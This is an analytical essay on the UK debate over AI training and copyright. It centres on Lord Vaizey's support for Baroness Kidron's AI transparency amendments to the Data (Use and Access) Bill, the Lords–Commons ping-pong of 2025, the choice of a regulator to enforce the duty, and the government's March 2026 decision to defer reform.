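On 6 March 2026 Vaizey's former committee, with a different membership, published a new report on AI and copyright. According to the Copyright Agency's *House of Lords report warns of dangers of unpaid use of content* (2026), the committee asked ministers to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and to create the conditions for a fair licensing market. Its chair, Baroness Keeley, said in a statement quoted in Advanced Television's *UK Lords warn of AI impact on creative industries* that weakening copyright to attract the biggest American companies would be "a race to the bottom".

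Twelve days later the government said that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but it did not rule out returning to the idea, and it did not choose a replacement. It had received 11,520 responses to the consultation, most of which rejected the proposal. Many were based on template letters from campaigning organisations, so the total is better evidence of how strongly the creative industries felt than of what the public thought. Some of the AI developers and researchers the proposal was meant to help were not won over either, because they considered it more restrictive than the rules in other countries and therefore unlikely to make the UK competitive.

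Ministers said they would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would serve both the economy and the public. In the meantime they would gather more evidence and follow the court cases and rules abroad. They also decided not to intervene in licensing for now, which is close to what Vaizey wants from the market. Many in the creative industries had asked for the same, though they expected transparency rules to come with it. The government acknowledged that it could not fully assess the effect of existing licensing deals because so little about them is public.

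The decision left the 1988 Act unchanged. A developer that copies the illustrator's drawings in the UK for a commercial image generator still generally needs her permission, even if it found them on someone else's blog. If it makes the copies in the United States, her claim will probably depend on whether an American court considers it fair use.

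## Transparency and who should enforce it

The illustrator can enforce her copyright only if she knows that a developer has copied her drawings. As Kidron said on 19 May 2025, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". Her amendments to the Data Bill would have led to a transparency duty, requiring developers to tell rights holders which works they had used. Vaizey supported the amendments but had his own view on who should enforce the duty.

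### The first version

Peers voted Kidron's original clauses into the bill on 28 January 2025, by 145 to 126. As Kidron explained to MPs in her *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the clauses would have required operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK to identify their crawlers and give creators enough detail to find out whether a particular work had been used. Operators would also have had to use separate crawlers for search and for AI training, so that a website could admit one and block the other. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, could have fined companies that broke the rules, and rights holders could have sued them.

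Lobbyists for the largest technology firms said that transparency rules could expose trade secrets. Kidron answered that a model's commercial value comes from how the developer selects and weights its data, and that each rights holder would learn only about their own work. This is a good answer when one illustrator asks, but it is less reassuring when hundreds of large publishers do, because the developer's combined replies could reveal a lot about its sources.

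The original clauses also went beyond transparency: they would have made companies with links to the UK comply with its copyright law even when they trained their models abroad. Kidron's later amendments left this out. They would have required an American developer with many British users to disclose that it had used the illustrator's drawings, but if it had copied them in the United States, she would probably still have had to sue there.

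UK Parliament's division list for January does not record Vaizey voting for or against the clauses. Only 22 Conservatives voted for them and none voted against, so his absence is weak evidence of his views.

### Four votes during ping-pong

After the Commons removed the clauses, Kidron proposed three successive replacements. The table shows the Lords votes and how Vaizey voted, taken from the division lists for 12 May, 19 May, 2 June and 4 June.

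| Date (2025) | Main requirement | Deadline | Enforcement | Lords vote | Vaizey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Developers publish information about their data and let rights holders identify every work of theirs that was used | Draft regulations within 12 months of the Act | Investigations and fines, with no regulator named | 272–125 | For |
| 19 May | Developers give rights holders information that lets them identify which works were used and how they were obtained | Draft regulations within six months of the government's report on AI and copyright | Left to ministers | 289–118 | For |
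| 2 June | Ministers make a statement on infringement and publish a draft bill on transparency | Within three months of the same report | Draft bill must provide for it, with no regulator named | 242–116 | For |
| 4 June | Peers insist on the 2 June text | Same | Same | 221–116 | For |

All three texts applied to any company that offered an AI model and either had a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market. They covered training, fine-tuning and the documents a model looks up when answering a question, and allowed lighter rules for small companies. The June text added that developers should name the third parties that had supplied their data, which would have helped rights holders trace their works through datasets others had assembled.

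Kidron changed the text mainly to meet the Commons' objections. MPs rejected the first replacement on grounds of financial privilege, the Commons' claim to the final say over taxes and public spending. She therefore let ministers decide how to enforce the second replacement, and told peers that it did not require ministers to spend money on enforcement. The Commons still rejected it because it "would involve charges on public funds", according to UK Parliament's paper for the next debate.

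The third replacement put the immediate duty on ministers instead of developers. Ministers would have had to publish a draft bill, but not to introduce it as a law. Kidron called this version a "just in case" and said the government should have accepted the previous one, according to Westminster Brief. The Commons rejected it too, on the grounds that the ministerial statement was "unnecessary", according to Parallel Parliament.

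Conservative support in the Lords fell with each vote, from 156 peers on 12 May to 83 on 4 June. On 2 June the party's front bench said it could not take part in prolonged ping-pong. Vaizey's speech that day was moderate, but two days later he still voted to insist on the amendment, which risked losing the whole bill through double insistence.

The Commons instead sent back the government's own amendments on reporting. On 11 June Lord Berkeley proposed adding a different kind of duty to the 1988 Act. Developers would have had to state publicly which unlicensed copyright works they had used and how they had obtained them. Rights holders could then have gone to court themselves, without a regulator. Berkeley thought developers would buy licences to avoid the publicity. But publishing the list would have exposed an honest developer to lawsuits that a dishonest one could have avoided by leaving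 works out, with little risk of anyone checking. Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote, telling peers "enough probably is enough", according to Westminster Brief.

### Online safety and the children's code

On 19 May, Vaizey made his best argument for immediate action. The government wanted to settle transparency together with licensing, technical standards and the other questions in its consultation. Baroness Jones said that regulating one issue first would "hamstring us in reaching the best outcome on all the others".

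Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative who had worked with Kidron on child safety, spoke against this before Vaizey did. She argued that Parliament should "test and learn" when it regulates digital technology (Parallel Parliament, *All 6 Baroness Harding of Winscombe contributions*). She said transparency would not be enough on its own, but that nobody in government had claimed it was unnecessary.

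Vaizey supported her with two precedents. The first was the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. He said Parliament began debating platform regulation in 2011 and took more than a decade to pass the Act, in "one of the most painful legislative processes I have ever seen". He asked peers to "think about the missed opportunities".

This shows that waiting can do harm, but the attempt to write one comprehensive law explains only part of the delay. Ministers did not publish a plan for the legislation until 2019, and the Act passed in 2023. For the first five years of the period, Vaizey was a minister in this field, in a government that had little interest in regulating the internet. His example is better evidence that governments put off regulation when they have no deadline, which is a good reason to put a deadline in the bill.

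His second precedent was the age-appropriate design code, which sets standards for how online services handle children's data. Kidron secured it through an amendment to a wider data protection bill. Vaizey said platforms now follow the code and that it has had an impact around the world. He correctly recalled that the Conservatives were in government when she first proposed it. He also thought he "may still have been a Minister", but he had left office in July 2016 and her amendment came in 2017 to 2018.

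The code's timetable weakens his argument a little, though the wrong date does not. Parliament passed the underlying Act in May 2018, the code took effect in September 2020, and companies then had a year to comply. The narrow law was much quicker than the Online Safety Act but still took more than three years to apply in full. Vaizey told Jones that she would be "very surprised" by how quickly a transparency law had an impact. Jones pointed out that Kidron's amendment would not take effect for 18 months and that neither side was offering an instant solution.

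Harding also said that the code had "driven real change", though she had helped to create it. A transparency duty would be harder to police than the code. Anyone can open an account on an app to check whether its settings for children have changed, but an outsider cannot compare a developer's disclosures with its training data without seeing its records. The duty would depend on a regulator with the power and skill to inspect those records.

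On 2 June, Jones gave a reasonable reply to the argument for speed, warning that Parliament had repeatedly rushed through laws that proved inadequate and then had to start again. The Digital Economy Act 2010, which Vaizey called unworkable, is a good example. But Kidron's text of 19 May largely met this concern, because it would have let ministers finish their report before drafting any regulations and would only have stopped them from putting off regulation indefinitely.

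Vaizey ended his speech of 19 May by taking up the Labour peer Lord Knight of Weymouth's remark that "we are in a pickle". According to Parallel Parliament, Knight wanted the bill passed quickly, partly to protect data flows between the UK and the EU, but thought the consultation had destroyed the creative sector's trust in ministers. He backed Kidron's amendment to give the Secretary of State another chance to reassure the sector. Vaizey expressed "enormous sympathy" for the government and said it could turn the situation around "in a flash" that afternoon.

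### A middle course

By 2 June the debate had become heated. Kidron had warned a fortnight earlier that without a timetable the creative industries would be gone or "in tatters" by the time the government acted. Vaizey told peers he would "steer a middle course". He did not expect the creative industries to collapse if the amendment failed, or British AI to come to "a grinding halt" if it passed.

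The first prediction has held so far. The amendment failed, and UK recorded music, for example, earned its highest-ever revenue in cash terms in 2025. Too little time has passed to show what AI will do to creative work. The second prediction remains untested because no version of the duty became law.

Vaizey's moderation makes him more believable than peers on either side who forecast disaster, but it makes the case for acting immediately less obvious. If the creative industries could survive without the amendment, a minister might reasonably ask for another year. Vaizey's answer has to be the one he gave on 19 May, that a government with no deadline may take ten years.

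He also criticised his own side, saying that it was not right "to undermine the motives" of people working with the government to find a solution. He believed he knew which "investor who advises the Government" Kidron had in mind, but did not name him. He said the man had given a great deal of time to this government and the previous one to keep Britain at the forefront of AI innovation. This was a fair defence of the adviser's sincerity, but sincere people can have conflicts of interest, and the defence does not settle whether an investor's advice should carry weight in a dispute that may affect his investments.

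### Why Ofcom?

In the same speech Vaizey described Ofcom as "a fine regulator doing a fine job of implementing the Online Safety Act". He told peers that they could pass the amendment and "bring in proper regulation with a good regulator such as Ofcom". The amendment named no regulator, so Ofcom was his own suggestion. He also overstated the amendment's effect, because a draft bill does not regulate anyone until Parliament passes it.

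Ofcom has experience of demanding information from large technology companies, including American ones. But Harding, an ally of Vaizey, had complained earlier in the bill's passage of "the risk-aversion of our regulators" in the digital field. She gave Ofcom as her example and credited the point to Kidron, another ally. Ofcom's record on copyright is not encouraging either, because the warning-letter scheme it was meant to oversee under the 2010 Act never started.

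Kidron had first chosen the ICO, which also oversees the children's code that Vaizey admired. She argued that the ICO had already studied the collection of web data for AI training as a personal data issue, and that developers would find one regulator easier to deal with than two. Her case was more specific than Vaizey's case for Ofcom. But neither body specialises in copyright, and either would need new staff and money.

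Vaizey chose an existing regulator, whereas Lord Holmes of Richmond, a fellow Conservative, proposed a new AI authority in March 2024. According to Hansard, the authority would have looked for gaps between existing regulators, and companies would have had to report to it any intellectual property they used. The Labour government has since preferred to work "largely through the existing regulators", as the minister Lord Vallance put it in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2025). Although Vaizey voted against ministers, his position on this point is closer to theirs than to Holmes's.

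Parallel Parliament (2026) reports that in March 2026 Lord Vaizey complained in the Lords about a "plethora" of AI initiatives and asked for a pause in announcements and better co-ordination. The bodies he listed included Innovate UK, the AI Security Institute and the British Business Bank, which fund or study technology but do not regulate it, so his complaint does not show that he opposes AI regulation. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the number of initiatives reflected AI's great potential benefits.

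### The government's practical objections

Jones had set out the practical case against a transparency duty on 12 May, straight after Vaizey's first speech (Parallel Parliament). Besides raising the problem of missing metadata, she said that nobody knew what the duty would cost businesses, that British AI companies might hesitate to offer their services in the UK, and that no existing body had the skills and resources to enforce the duty. She also said that transparency would not be "a silver bullet" for small creators who wanted redress in the courts.

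Vaizey did not answer the point about metadata in either of his later speeches. Harding had tried to in January by noting that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek did not answer questions about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. She took this as a sign that developers can control what their models include. But blocking a topic is much easier than tracing the owner of every picture in a dataset. Kidron gave a better answer by describing a five-hour meeting she had hosted with creatives, AI companies and technical experts. She said they had found many possible solutions and agreed that the incentives had to change first.

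A developer could at least list the web pages it took material from, even if it did not know who owned the pictures on them. The illustrator could then check the list for her own website, but she would still have trouble finding the unsigned copies on other people's blogs.

Vaizey's only comment on cost was his prediction that British AI would not grind to a halt. The amendments let ministers reduce the burden on small companies, which helps his case, but he gave no figures, and the government had none either. Kidron argued that developers with licences would find disclosure easy because they would already have records of the licensed works. That is probably true for those works, but a developer that had also scraped millions of web pages would have far more to sort through.

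Vaizey came closest to answering the objection about enforcement. Jones had said that the job could not be "dropped on the first regulator that comes to mind". Three weeks later, Vaizey proposed Ofcom, a plausible candidate, but did not explain how it would acquire the skills or who would pay.

The same suggestion could help small creators more than Vaizey claimed. If Ofcom could order a developer to disclose its sources, the illustrator would not have to pay a lawyer to get this information. But a regulator that enforced only disclosure could not make the developer pay her. She would still need to negotiate a licence or go to court, and Jones accepted on 19 May that this is harder for individuals than for large creative companies.

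### What the Act requires

The Data Bill became law in June 2025 without a transparency duty for AI developers. The government had made some concessions on 2 June. It shortened the deadline for its report and economic impact assessment from 12 months to nine, and promised Parliament a progress report if they were not ready within six months. It also agreed that the main report would cover models trained overseas, how any rules should be enforced and who should enforce them. Kidron welcomed these changes but said they did not "add up to a real change".

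In the last debate, on 11 June, Jones promised that the government's plans would give rights holders as much protection as possible "via transparency, enforcement and remuneration". The report would contain proposals for achieving this, developed with the help of technical and parliamentary working groups. One peer asked why ministers would not at least take a power to act later, which they need not use. Jones replied that ministers already had sufficient powers to bring in regulations once the work was finished. She also said the government was considering wider AI legislation, which she expected to address the creative sector, but she gave no date.

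When the report came out in March 2026, ministers put off any change to the law. The amendment that peers passed on 19 May 2025 would have given ministers six months from the report's publication, until 18 September 2026, to put draft transparency regulations before Parliament.
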